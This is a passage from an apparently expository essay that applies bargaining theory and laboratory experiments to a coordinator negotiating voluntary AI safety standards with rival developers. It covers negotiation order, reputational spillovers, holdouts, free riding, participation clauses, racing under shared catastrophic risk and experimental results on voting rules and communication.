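Suppose each deal creates a gain of 1, which the coordinator shares with the developer that signs it. If both developers sign, each deal also adds 0.2 to the other developer's gain. The stronger developer makes the offer 80% of the time in its negotiation with the coordinator, and the weaker one 40% of the time in its own. The coordinator expects a total of 0.94 if it starts with the weaker developer and 0.86 if it starts with the stronger one.

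The difference arises because the first developer to sign expects the other to follow, and so values its own deal more. The coordinator can capture this extra value only if it makes the offer, which happens more often with the weaker developer. If each deal instead lowers the other signer's payoff by 0.2, the coordinator expects 0.66 when it starts with the weaker developer and 0.74 when it starts with the stronger one.

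Negotiation consultants often advise getting the easy parties on board first, and the example supports this when developers benefit from one another's deals. But that order may leave the group worse off. In Münster and Reisinger's model, each deal also sets a level of activity, such as how thoroughly a developer tests its models. The total gain is largest when the coordinator starts with the *stronger* developer. This holds whether the deals help or harm the other developer.

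This is because the coordinator and the first developer ignore the second developer's share of the later gain when they choose their terms. If the second developer is weak, that share is small, so the first deal comes closer to what is best for all three. A coordinator that starts with the weaker developer may therefore get a larger share of a smaller total. Münster and Reisinger find that the loss can leave almost no gain in some cases. If the benefits between developers are very large, the coordinator may prefer to start with the stronger one, because starting with the weaker one would reduce the total too much.

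When developers benefit from each other's deals, the coordinator may do better still by negotiating with both at once. Neither developer can see whether the other talks have failed, so each bargains as if the other had signed. The coordinator can therefore expect a better outcome if one negotiation breaks down. When a deal with one developer harms the other, the coordinator does better to negotiate in sequence, starting with the stronger developer.

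These results assume that nobody renegotiates the first deal after the second. That is reasonable for a vaccine order but less so for a safety standard, which the parties will have to revise. The main model also assumes that a developer that does not sign is unaffected by the other developer's deal, although Münster and Reisinger report that their results hold when they relax this assumption.

### When every developer sees a concession

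The analysis so far has assumed that a concession to one developer does not change what the others believe about the coordinator. In practice, the others would probably take it as evidence that the coordinator will give way to them too. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) study this problem in *Reputational Spillovers*, using a model in which a central player negotiates with two others at the same time.

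Each pair has a fixed sum to divide, and each side insists on the same large share, say 70%, until one gives in and accepts 30%. Any party may be *committed*, meaning it will never give in, but only that party knows whether it is. Its *reputation* is the probability the others assign to its being committed.

If the two negotiations are completely separate, each follows a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul from 2000. The side with the weaker reputation gives in immediately with probability

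1 − (weaker reputation)/(stronger reputation).

If it does not, both sides hold out, and from then on each gives in at the same constant rate. On average, the side with the stronger reputation for toughness gets more than 30%, while the other gets exactly 30%.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser link the negotiations by assuming that the central player is committed in both or in neither, and that everyone sees every concession. If a coordinator gives in to developer A, developer B learns that the coordinator is not committed and has no reason to give in. The coordinator therefore immediately gives in to B as well.

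Linking the talks changes what the parties get only if one developer has a stronger reputation than both the coordinator and the other developer. In that case, the coordinator gets less in total than it would in separate talks if its reputation lies between those of the two developers, and the same total if its reputation is no stronger than the weaker developer's.

Suppose the stronger developer is twice as likely to be committed as the coordinator, and the coordinator is twice as likely to be committed as the weaker developer. The coordinator divides a gain of 1 with each developer. In separate talks, it gets 0.3 from the stronger developer and 0.5 from the weaker one. In linked talks, it gets 0.3 from each, so its total falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The loss is the same however small the probabilities are, as long as their ratios don't change.

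The weaker developer does much better against the coordinator in linked talks because the stronger developer waits at first. If the coordinator holds out during this stage, it delays both agreements, although only the weaker developer might give in. The coordinator is therefore willing to hold out, rather than concede to both developers immediately, only if the weaker developer is giving in at a faster rate than usual.

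If the weaker developer is expected to give in quickly and doesn't, it soon looks committed. Its reputation therefore catches up during the talks, so it has less need to make the early concession that gave the coordinator its advantage in separate talks. If the coordinator has enough at stake with the stronger developer, it may itself have to give in at the start with some probability, and the weaker developer could then get better terms.

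Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also solve one example with three developers numerically. Each pair again divides 1, and the party that gives in gets 0.3.

| | Strongest developer | Middle developer | Weakest developer | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being committed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Payoff in separate talks | 0.516 | 0.470 | 0.300 | 0.952 |
| Payoff in linked talks | 0.397 | 0.449 | 0.432 | 0.900 |

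In separate talks, the coordinator gets 0.3 from each of the two stronger developers and 0.352 from the weakest. In linked talks, it has about a one-third chance of giving in to everyone at the start, and it gets only 0.3 from each developer, which reduces its total by about 5%. Only the weakest developer gains. This single numerical example does not show how the loss changes as more developers join.

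Hiding only the terms of an agreement may not help the coordinator. In one variant of the model, the other developer learns that the coordinator has reached an agreement but not which side gave in. Committed parties never give in, so any agreement suggests that the coordinator may not be committed. Even if all three parties start with equal reputations, the coordinator must then give in at the start with some probability. This makes both developers better off than in separate talks and leaves the coordinator's payoff unchanged. A coordinator with a slightly stronger reputation than the developers would be worse off. To get the results of separate talks, the coordinator would have to hide the agreements themselves, which would be difficult if developers are supposed to adopt the standard publicly.

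The model may overstate the problem for a coordinator that can explain why it treats developers differently. For example, a reduced fee for a startup is little evidence that the coordinator would exempt a leading developer from outside audits. The model also assumes that each deal has value on its own, so it leaves out the holdout problem that arises when the coordinator needs every developer to sign.

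### Experiments with holdouts

Most experiments on holdouts concern *land assembly*, in which a buyer needs several neighbouring plots and any one owner can block the project. Winn and McCarter (2016), in *Who's Holding Out?*, ran such an experiment with 150 students. In each negotiation, a buyer made private offers to two sellers at the same time, for up to five rounds. The contracts were contingent, so the buyer paid nothing unless both sellers accepted. Each round without a deal cost everyone 5% of their earnings. Nobody knew exactly how much the others valued the plots, and in about a third of negotiations the sellers could be expected to value them more than the buyer.

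There were three versions, with 45 negotiations in each:

| | Sellers who rejected a profitable offer | Available gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer needs both plots | 22.6% | 18.1% |
| Buyer can buy a less valuable substitute | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Buyer can force a sale | 4.3% | 18.6% |

When the buyer needed both plots, delay accounted for more than four-fifths of the loss. Buyers completed the purchase in 23 of the 32 negotiations where it would have created a gain. Holdouts were only partly to blame for the delay, because 60% of the buyers' final offers were below the amount that would have maximized their expected profit in the first round. A coordinator that blames the last developer to sign may therefore have caused some of the delay by offering too little.

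The substitute was worth only 80% as much to the buyer as the two plots together, yet it reduced holdouts by about 70%. Buyers with a substitute made higher first offers on average (64 points compared with 59), although theory predicts that they will offer less. The difference was not statistically significant. Winn and McCarter suggest that buyers without a substitute may have made low offers because they feared overpaying one seller and having too little left for the other. For a coordinator, the equivalent of a substitute might be a weaker standard that needs fewer signatures.

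Forced sales reduced holdouts just as well but saved nothing overall. Buyers and sellers spent money trying to influence the price, and buyers sometimes forced sales of plots that were worth more to the sellers than to the buyers. Forcing the last developer to join a standard could cause similar problems if it led to a legal fight over terms, or if that developer had good reason to refuse.

Buyers have even less trouble when they can do without one of the sellers. Winn and McCarter describe a 2011 experiment by Cadigan and colleagues in which buyers needed only two of three plots. All 64 groups reached a deal, in an average of 1.85 rounds. In a 2012 experiment by Parente and Winn, buyers again needed two of three plots but had only one round, and only 6 of 768 attempts failed. Across land-assembly experiments, the Mercatus Center puts the average failure rate at 9.8%, with a range of 0% to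 59.4%.

*Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011) examines the order of bargaining, again with one buyer and two sellers. Theory predicts the reversal in the example with a gain of 8. The first seller should earn more under contingent contracts, and the second should earn more under non-contingent ones, as an earlier version of the paper explains.

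When one seller had an advantage in the experiment, it was the first seller under non-contingent contracts, the opposite of the prediction. Most sellers also said they would rather bargain first, although common advice about holdouts is to go last. Non-contingent contracts caused more delay and more failed deals, so the experiment supports using contingent contracts even though it contradicts the theory about who benefits from them. The experiment involved only two sellers, who had complete information and lost nothing by delaying, so the order might matter more in a larger group where delay hurts the parties.

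In these experiments, people could communicate mainly through offers and replies. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, instead let three people negotiate by chat for five minutes. One player was indispensable because no group could earn anything without them, and all three players together could earn more than that player and one partner. The other two players were interchangeable, and the experimenters varied how much the indispensable player could earn with only one of them.

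The indispensable player received more when it could do better with a single partner, but many groups still split the total equally. It got a very large payoff only by leaving out one of the smaller players. In a separate version, a player who added nothing to any group still received about a fifth of the total on average. Players took longer to agree when the indispensable player had more power, so they were not simply ignoring their bargaining positions. But a coordinator that everyone needs should not expect its partners to accept a division based on bargaining power alone.

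### Developers that join forces

Developers could respond to separate talks by negotiating as a bloc. If the coordinator needs every signature, this should *help* the coordinator, because the developers would share one veto instead of each demanding a payment for its own. In the example with a gain of 8, a bloc of three would split the gain equally with the coordinator. The coordinator would keep 4 instead of 1, and the developers would get a total of 4 instead of 7.

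Bargaining jointly may have a different effect when each deal is valuable without the others. Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler (2002) show in *Decentralized versus collective bargaining* that when two parties bargain jointly with a third, their combined gain can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the possible contracts and on what each party gets without a deal.

*Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* (Berninghaus, Güth and Keser, 1999) tested this case with 144 students in 16 independent groups. Players X and Y could each negotiate with Z over 97 points or, if both voted for it, negotiate jointly over 194 points and split their part equally. Y had a better fallback than X and was predicted to prefer separate talks. Each side stated a demand and a lower bottom line, and the negotiation failed if the two bottom lines added up to more than the points available.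 The students played 20 rounds, with the groups reshuffled each time.

X and Y joined forces 40% of the time, even though theory predicted that Y would always refuse. The average payoffs, including failed negotiations, were as follows:

| | X | Y | Z | Negotiations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate talks | 41.0 | 44.5 | 84.6 | 11.6% |
| Joint talks | 42.1 | 42.1 | 69.8 | 22.7% |

Z earned about 15 points less in joint talks, compared with a predicted loss of 6, while X's and Y's earnings did not change significantly. Joint talks also failed nearly twice as often. *Unity suggests strength*, the published version of the study from 2003, attributes Z's loss to these failures and the failures to the merged pair's higher ambitions. Part of the explanation may be that tougher bargainers chose to join forces, since players who voted for joint talks tended to make higher demands.

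A coordinator that can reach a useful agreement with each developer separately may therefore have reason to fear that they will negotiate as a bloc. If it needs every developer to agree, it would have to weigh the greater risk of failure with a bloc against the benefit of facing one veto instead of several. The experiment does not test that trade-off, because either X or Y could make a deal with Z without the other.

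## Developers that can stay outside the standard

A voluntary standard binds only the developers that sign it, whereas a vote can also bind those that lose. A developer that refuses to sign may even do better than the signers, because it still benefits if their caution prevents a disaster or a public backlash. The coordinator cannot pressure such a *free rider* by threatening to go ahead without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this problem for frontier AI, where one careless developer could devastate the whole industry and leave its competitors with most of the losses.

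### How many developers sign

Suppose that a developer loses 5 by signing, and that each signature gives every developer, including the outsiders, a benefit of 2. With s signers, each signer gets 2s − 5 and each outsider gets 2s. The signers gain from signing only if there are at least three of them.

With three signers, each gets 1 and every outsider gets 6. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then abandon the standard rather than lose 1 each, and everyone would get 0. No outsider wants to join either, since a fourth signer would get 3 instead of 6. Four signers would not be stable, because any one of them could leave and get 6 while the other three continued.

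An agreement is therefore stable if no signer would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Three signers meet both conditions whether there are four developers or forty, but the gain that they miss grows quickly:

| Developers | Total gain if three sign | Total gain if all sign | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 75% |
| 10 | 45 | 150 | 30% |
| 40 | 225 | 3,000 | 7.5% |

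In this example, the stable number of signers is the cost of signing divided by the benefit each signature brings to each developer, rounded up. A large agreement can therefore be stable, but only if each signature benefits the group barely more than it costs. Thirty-nine of the forty developers would sign if the benefit were 0.13 instead of 2. They would pay a total of 195, and the whole group would be only 7.8 better off.

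Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies this problem for treaties, which no third party can enforce. One of its models determines the number of signatories, the terms and the outsiders' behaviour together. The other is an infinitely repeated game in which the agreed punishments must be ones that countries would not want to renegotiate. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) reaches a similar result with more general cost and benefit functions. Large coalitions become stable when cutting emissions gets much cheaper, but countries could then get the same benefits by acting alone.

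This has exceptions, since under some conditions a large coalition can be stable even when there is a lot to gain. It is also less discouraging for a handful of leading AI developers than for nearly 200 countries. If only four developers matter, an agreement among three of them would achieve most of the possible gain.

### What the coordinator can ask for

If the coordinator makes the proposals and can charge signers a fee, each of the three signers will pay at most 1, because it would get 0 if the standard collapsed. So the coordinator can collect at most 3, even when forty developers together gain 225. Almost all of that gain goes to the 37 outsiders, who have no reason to pay for something they already receive.

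The coordinator may also struggle to find three signers. A developer that refuses gets 6 if another takes its place, so each has a reason to refuse early. *Not it* (McEvoy 2009) describes the theoretical prediction that parties will race to opt out first and leave the burden to those still undecided. If developers declare their decisions publicly, one after another, and cannot change them, the last three sign. A coordinator that controls only the order of these declarations would therefore decide which developers bear the burden of signing.

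Developers that stay outside the standard might pay others to sign it. Ansink and Withagen model "supporters", which stay outside a climate coalition but give its members money. They find that supporters exist in equilibrium under mild conditions, and that their payments enlarge the coalition and benefit everyone, including free riders.

In the example, this would cost 12 in total, because adding a fourth signer makes all four dispensable and each would then need a payment of 3 to stay. An outsider gains only 2 from the fourth signature, so at least six outsiders would have to contribute, and each would prefer that the others paid.

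### Staying away from the talks

According to the Coase theorem, parties that can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that this overlooks the decision to take part. If participation is voluntary, each party makes that decision on its own beforehand, and only those that take part can bargain with one another.

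The forty-developer example shows how much this first step can matter. Suppose that developers decide independently whether to attend, and that those who attend sign if at least three turn up. In one equilibrium, all of them attend with the same probability. With four developers, that probability is 50%, and enough of them attend 31% of the time. With forty, it is only about 2%, so the talks produce a standard about 5% of the time, and otherwise too few developers attend for the coordinator's skill in drafting to help.

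Dixit and Olson's model has equilibria that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even a very small cost of taking part undermines the efficient one. They end by outlining a form of coercion that would restore efficiency.

The experiment in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) partly supports the theory. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, especially when they were larger. Letting people talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate, which suggests that a convener needs to do more than arrange a preliminary discussion.

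The outcome also depends on whether "voluntary" participation includes the right to leave the talks for good. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, consider talks with many rounds in which joining is final but a party that stays out can still join later. Given enough rounds, everyone joins. They reject this as a defence of the Coase theorem because it denies parties that right. A coordinator that keeps inviting reluctant developers back can therefore expect to succeed only if those developers cannot commit to ignoring the invitations.

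### Making every signature count

Under a *minimum-participation clause*, a standard takes effect only if a given number of developers sign. Suppose all forty developers must sign. A developer that refuses then blocks the standard and gets 0, while one that signs gets 75, so all forty sign. If the coordinator can also set fees, the most it could collect rises from 3 to 3,000. The power to write this clause could therefore be worth far more than the power to draft the rest of the standard.

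It is hard to make developers believe a clause that requires everyone to sign. If 39 had signed and one refused, the 39 would each gain 73 by dropping the clause and going ahead. A developer that expects them to do so will refuse, and get 78. Putting the clause in a contract does not help if the same 39 can cancel the contract and sign another. With a minimum of three signers, nobody needs to trust the clause, because two signers would lose by going ahead. Requiring everyone to sign also lets each developer hold out for better terms.

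A threshold of thirty would allow ten refusals and still give each signer 55. Outsiders would get 60, so developers would compete to be among the ten. The coordinator also may not know which developers can comply cheaply. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that succeed only if a certain fraction of members take a costly action, when each member knows only its own cost. The organizer cannot force anyone to act or to report costs honestly. In very large groups, the organizer can do little better than rely on volunteers. In groups of limited size, however, a well-designed organization does much better than an unorganized group of the same size, even where the chance of success falls towards zero as the group grows.

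*Conditional commitments* have a similar effect without a common text. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues suggest in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) that each country pass a law stating what it will do if others do enough in return. The laws would then bind every country to the most ambitious combination of actions that satisfies all the conditions.

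Suppose developers A and C each promise to match the shortest safety review among the others, up to 30 days, and B promises the same up to 20 days. All three must then hold 20-day reviews. If B lowers its limit to 10, A and C also drop to 10, so B cannot free-ride on their longer reviews. But the most reluctant developer still sets the level for everyone, as it does under unanimity. Developers would also need a contract or regulation to make their promises as binding as a law.

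This leaves a coordinator with little to draft. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a mediator could still recommend proposals, check what the parties report and judge whether the parties can comply. They doubt it could enforce anything, because the parties would have to trust it and it is unclear where its power would come from.

### Benefits reserved for members

In the original example, a developer that joins an agreement of three or more gives up 5 and gains only 2 from its own contribution to safety. A members-only benefit worth at least 3 would make up the difference, so every developer would want to sign, however many there were.

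Part of this benefit may come from safety itself. A certified developer might win cautious customers or pay less for insurance, so safety would not be a pure public good. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models firms that build products on one provider's language model and bear the cost of their own accidents. In the model, competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

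The provider's safety work has the features of a public good, because it improves every firm's product. Firms cut back their own safety training as the provider does more, and the fees they negotiate do not fully reward the provider's work. Suppose the firms pay a subscription, have as much bargaining power as the provider, and do some safety training of their own. If the value of the provider's training data to them grows with the square root of its quantity, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more data, but separate fee negotiations do not lead them to do so. A coordinator could organize the joint payment and earn a share of the gain.

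These results concern errors such as toxic output or bad advice. The model explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and assumes identical firms and a single provider. Customers may reward a developer for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to reward it for reducing a danger everyone shares.

Reserving benefits for members also fails if outsiders can buy them later. Ellingsen and Paltseva illustrate this with two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a basic one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But if family A refuses to contribute, family B does best to buy the basic cable and sell A access for 10. A then gains 10 and B only 5. B could shut A out, but would then lose A's payment.

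In their version with many parties, the size of the club depends on how well outsiders can bargain for access later. With ten parties and a fixed cost of 0.1, all ten join at the start if outsiders can keep half the value of access, but only seven join if outsiders can keep 60%, and three if they can keep 80%. When a founder instead recruits members one at a time, it signs up only one other party. Each new member improves what the club provides, which makes waiting outside more attractive and the next member more expensive to recruit. A standards body that needs money would face the same temptation to certify latecomers for a low fee, and developers that foresaw this would wait.

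### A matchmaker for rival developers

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a coordinator that provides the members-only benefit itself. The coordinator pairs developers that could gain from sharing computing power or data, charges a fee for each deal and spends it on AI safety research. Participation is voluntary, so the fee must be lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it without the coordinator.

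Suppose a deal would raise two developers' combined value by 20, and arranging it themselves would cost them 12. The coordinator can then charge at most 12. Once introduced, though, the developers could make their next deal privately and save 6 each. Kapelko proposes excluding developers that do this from all future deals. With one deal per round and a fee of 12, exclusion would cost each developer 4 a round, which deters a developer only if its discount factor δ is above 0.6. With a fee of 6, a δ above 0.3 would be enough. Private deals are therefore hardest to deter when the coordinator charges the maximum fee.

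Kapelko gives members a vote on the fee and on admissions, which would limit the matchmaker's power to exploit the threat of exclusion. The greater problem is that the deals speed up AI development. The fee is supposed to equal the expected harm from this acceleration, but developers will not pay more than they gain. If the harm from the deal above were 50, no voluntary fee could cover it. Kapelko assumes that developers gain far more than any reasonable fee, which seems doubtful if the harm includes a global catastrophe. The plan also fails, however many deals are arranged, if too much of the research it funds makes AI more capable.

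### Penalties on outsiders

A penalty of 3 for refusing to sign would have the same effect as a members-only benefit of 3, but someone has to impose the penalty. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked agreements instead of a single treaty. Developers could similarly agree on tests for biological threats without first settling how fast development may go.

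Governments are better placed than a private coordinator to impose penalties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a treaty between China and the NATO countries and predicts that these countries would press other states to sign, because the danger extends to all of humanity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that governments require AI developers to carry insurance. Rules that encouraged developers to insure one another could in effect force all of them into a system of self-regulation and protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Developers might benefit from this, since a major accident could destroy public trust in the whole industry.

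Compulsory membership would bring back the coordinator's power from the earlier voting models, because developers could no longer leave.

### When one developer can endanger everyone

The example with three signers assumes that the signers' caution protects the other developers even if they do nothing. That may be wrong for a disaster that a single developer could cause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm alone determines the risk, so if one firm races, the other cannot reduce the risk by slowing down. The racing firm gains a commercial lead but gets no protection from the other firm's caution.

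Fear of disaster may not persuade developers to sign in this situation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes most of the prize and a disaster harms both sides equally. Waiting offers no protection if the rival will go ahead anyway. In Kapelko's version of the model, suppose that entering the race costs 1, the loser gets 20% of the prize, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10. Developers then race once the prize exceeds 3.3, although even the winner can expect a net loss unless the prize exceeds 15. If each side would lose 20 in a disaster instead, the winner's break-even prize rises to 27.5, but developers still race once the prize exceeds 3.3.

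Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion because the firms in their model can respond to each other. Both can keep pace with safety research, without any signed agreement, if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a departure. This threat weakens if firms can hide their progress. In the earlier numerical example, if racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 15% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%, pacing survives as long as each firm can see the other's progress within 8.1 years. If those rates are 100% and 95%, so that a lead is worth much more, the limit is about seven and a half months.

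A coordinator could therefore contribute more by verifying progress inside the companies than by drafting rules. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, as one way to shorten the delay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related point that an agreement between two states is likely to be more stable when the first to break it gains only a small advantage in the race. If pacing would collapse without its inspections, the coordinator could in theory demand a large part of the 3.3 years of profit that each firm gains from pacing. It could demand much less if another evaluator could do the same job.

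Developers may have no reason to free ride on some parts of a standard. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers developers that need their AI systems to be compatible to avoid destructive conflicts. Each developer may prefer a different arrangement, but a developer that departs from the agreed one also harms itself, so the agreement needs no enforcement. If one developer can commit to its preferred arrangement first, the other does best to follow. A coordinator's right to make the first proposal could therefore be valuable for compatibility rules, even if the coordinator has little power over rules that developers would rather leave others to follow.

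## Laboratory experiments on group size, voting rule and communication

In laboratory experiments, proposers usually get more than an equal share, but much less than the stationary equilibrium predicts. As the group grows, their share of the money falls but tends to rise relative to an equal share. Letting people talk before the proposal has a larger effect than changing the cost of delay. Talking helps the proposer under majority rule but removes the proposer's advantage under unanimity.

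### Groups of three and seven

Miller and Vanberg tested the effect of group size directly with 101 students at the University of Oxford, who divided £20 in groups of three or £50 in groups of seven. Proposals needed a majority in some sessions and unanimity in others. The money was halved each time a proposal failed (δ = 0.5). Each student played 15 games, and the computer reshuffled the groups after each one. In every round, each member wrote a proposal and voted on everyone else's, and a lottery then chose which proposal counted.

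These are the shares that proposers demanded for themselves in the first round:

| | Predicted | Most common | Average | Average ratio to an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 3 members | 83% | 50% | 40% | 1.21 |
| Majority, 7 members | 76% | 25% | 25% | 1.75 |
| Unanimity, 3 members | 66% | 34% | 36% | 1.07 |
| Unanimity, 7 members | 52% | 15% | 18% | 1.28 |

As group size increased from three to seven, the average demand fell under both rules, but its ratio to an equal share rose. The excess over an equal share also rose, from 7 to 11 percentage points under majority rule and from 2 to 4 under unanimity. All three changes were in the direction the formulas predict, but the excess was only 7% to 17% of the predicted amount.

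Under majority rule, most proposers either paid everyone or paid only the members whose votes they needed. In groups of seven, 42% of proposals gave something to all seven members and 45% to just four. Another 10% paid five members, perhaps to guard against a single no vote. Proposers most often demanded 25% for themselves, which is an equal share among four people. Under unanimity, proposers could not leave anyone out, and nearly two-thirds of the demands in groups of seven were within two percentage points of an equal share.

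### How often proposals fail

First-round proposals, which should always pass in theory, passed at these rates:

| | 3 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Individual responders were no harder to satisfy in the larger groups. Under unanimity, 91% of their votes were yes in groups of seven, compared with 84% in groups of three. But six responders had to agree instead of two, and if each independently voted yes 91% of the time, all six would agree only 57% of the time. Miller and Vanberg also attribute the failures to many people rejecting less than an equal share and to proposers in large groups demanding more relative to an equal share.

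If every second proposal passed, these failures would cost a group of seven under unanimity 16.5% of the money, or about 2.4 percentage points per member, while the average proposer's excess would cost each responder only 0.7 points. A developer in such a group would therefore have more reason to worry about proposals failing than about who makes them.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock conjectured in 1962 that requiring broader consent would hinder agreement more in larger groups. Miller and Vanberg did not find this. Unanimity lowered the passage rate by 14 percentage points in groups of three and by 8 in groups of seven. However, they ran only two sessions for each combination of group size and voting rule. When they allow for students in the same session influencing one another, the effect of group size remains clear, but the effect of unanimity is only weakly significant.

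*Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013), an earlier experiment, provides better evidence that unanimity makes people tougher. It had 48 students in groups of three, and each failed proposal destroyed 10% of the money. First-round proposals passed 87% of the time under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Responders who were offered about 30%, which in theory is just enough for them to accept, refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule.

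Refusing an offer is less risky under unanimity because the next proposer cannot leave anyone out, but responders gained little by refusing. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow, responders who had refused an average of 28% were offered an average of 32% in the next round. Because the total had shrunk by a tenth, that was worth 28.8% of the original money.

Delay can be worthwhile because the gain from an agreement may grow. Suppose three developers could divide a gain of 1 now or 1.4 next round, when a lottery will again choose the proposer. Each expects about 0.47 from waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can win one vote by offering 0.47 and keep 0.53, so it makes a deal now and the group loses the extra 0.4. Under unanimity, it would need two votes and keep only 0.07, so it waits.

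In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) ran laboratory experiments on bargaining in which a future gain was uncertain. Unanimity was more efficient than majority rule when theory predicted it would be, and the two rules did equally well when theory predicted no difference. Negotiators voting on a standard by majority could similarly settle on weak tests too early if better ones were likely to be available soon.

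### Results from many experiments together

Baranski and Morton pooled the majority-rule experiments in which all members had equal bargaining power. The table gives the average share that proposers demanded in the first round of games 6 to 10, when they had some experience but could not talk to the other members. The ranges cover different values of δ. The last column is 2/(n + 1), the share a proposer would get by splitting the money equally among a bare majority.

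| Members | Observed | Predicted | Equal split among a bare majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The simple rule in the last column fits the data better than the theory does for every group size. In one of the first experiments of this kind, Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton also concluded that an equal split within a winning coalition best described their students' behaviour.

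If developers followed this rule, the proposer's only advantage would be that it is certain to be in the coalition, while each of the others has an even chance. With eleven developers, the proposer would get 0.17, compared with 0.59 in the stationary equilibrium at δ = 0.9. The ratio of its share to an equal share would rise with group size but stay below 2. The difference between the two shares would fall from 0.17 with three developers to 0.08 with eleven, whereas in the stationary equilibrium it would rise.

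The pooled data do not show whether the excess over an equal share rises or falls as groups grow. If the typical shares are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.26, the excess is 0.17 with three members, 0.20 with five and 0.12 with seven, and the ratio to an equal share is 1.5, 2.0 and 1.8. Only one experiment, Miller and Vanberg's, had groups of seven, with just 28 students under majority rule. Its groups of three also demanded less than those in other experiments, so the fall between five and seven members may reflect differences between experiments rather than group size.

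The cost of delay had no significant effect on what proposers demanded. In groups of three, they asked for 0.50 when a failure destroyed half of the money and 0.52 when it destroyed nothing. Responders, however, were more willing to accept an offer when delay was expensive, so proposals failed less often. A convener that speeds up the talks might therefore get more refusals without more modest proposals.

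Failed proposers faced considerable retaliation. In groups of three, the other members' next proposals offered the failed proposer an average of 17% of the money and each other 32%. In groups of five, members who had voted against the proposal offered the failed proposer 11% and the others 17% each, while those who had voted for it did not retaliate.

Baranski and Morton also summarize an experiment by Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer (2003) in which groups of five students divided money. Groups whose members could amend proposals took longer to agree but were more likely to divide the money equally among everyone. This supports Baron and Ferejohn's argument that a right to amend limits the proposer's advantage, at least in groups of this kind.

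### Communication

In theory, talk that binds nobody should make no difference, because the parties can already work out what each vote is worth. In practice it makes a large one. In three experiments, proposers got these shares of the money in proposals that passed:

| | Predicted | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 5 members | 68% | 44% | 58% |
| Majority, 3 members | 67% | 48% | 64% |
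| Unanimity, 5 members | 36% | 26% | 20% |

The first row comes from *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014). Groups of five students at the University of California, Los Angeles, divided 250 tokens by majority vote, and the total shrank by 20% after each failed proposal. In some sessions, members could message anyone in the group between the computer naming the proposer and the proposer submitting an offer. In the last five games, proposers got an average of 144 tokens with chat and 110 without.

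This happened because members were in effect bidding against one another in private for a place in the coalition. In 93% of the conversations in those last games, at least one responder told the proposer how much it wanted for its vote, while hardly anyone appealed to fairness. Responders started most of these discussions about prices, and fewer than 10% of the messages in them went to the whole group.

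Baranski and Kagel (2015), in *Communication in legislative bargaining*, found the same effect in groups of three, even though delay cost their students nothing. Responders could talk only to the proposer, who talked to them one at a time. From the second game on, a responder asked the proposer to give the third member nothing in more than 80% of cases, usually so that the two of them could share more. The proposer's share was about the same with and without chat in the first game, but rose quickly with chat after that.

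Responders who offered their vote for very little were more likely to break their word, so proposers often chose someone else or paid slightly more than a responder had asked for. In a second version, where all members could talk to one another, the proposer still gained from communication, but somewhat less than when the conversations were separate.

Under unanimity, members can't compete for a place in the coalition because everyone must be included. In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) repeated the five-member experiment but required all five votes. When members could chat, 94% of the first-round proposals that passed in the last five games were exact equal splits. Almost everyone who discussed the game did so in messages to the whole group, and 80% of those conversations included an appeal to fairness.

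Communication also prevented most delays. In the last five games, 44% of first-round proposals failed in groups without chat, and these groups lost 15% of the money on average, compared with 7% and 1% in groups with chat. The groups without chat had become worse at reaching agreement with practice, as only 6% of their proposals had failed in the first game. As they gained experience, proposers asked for more and responders refused more often.

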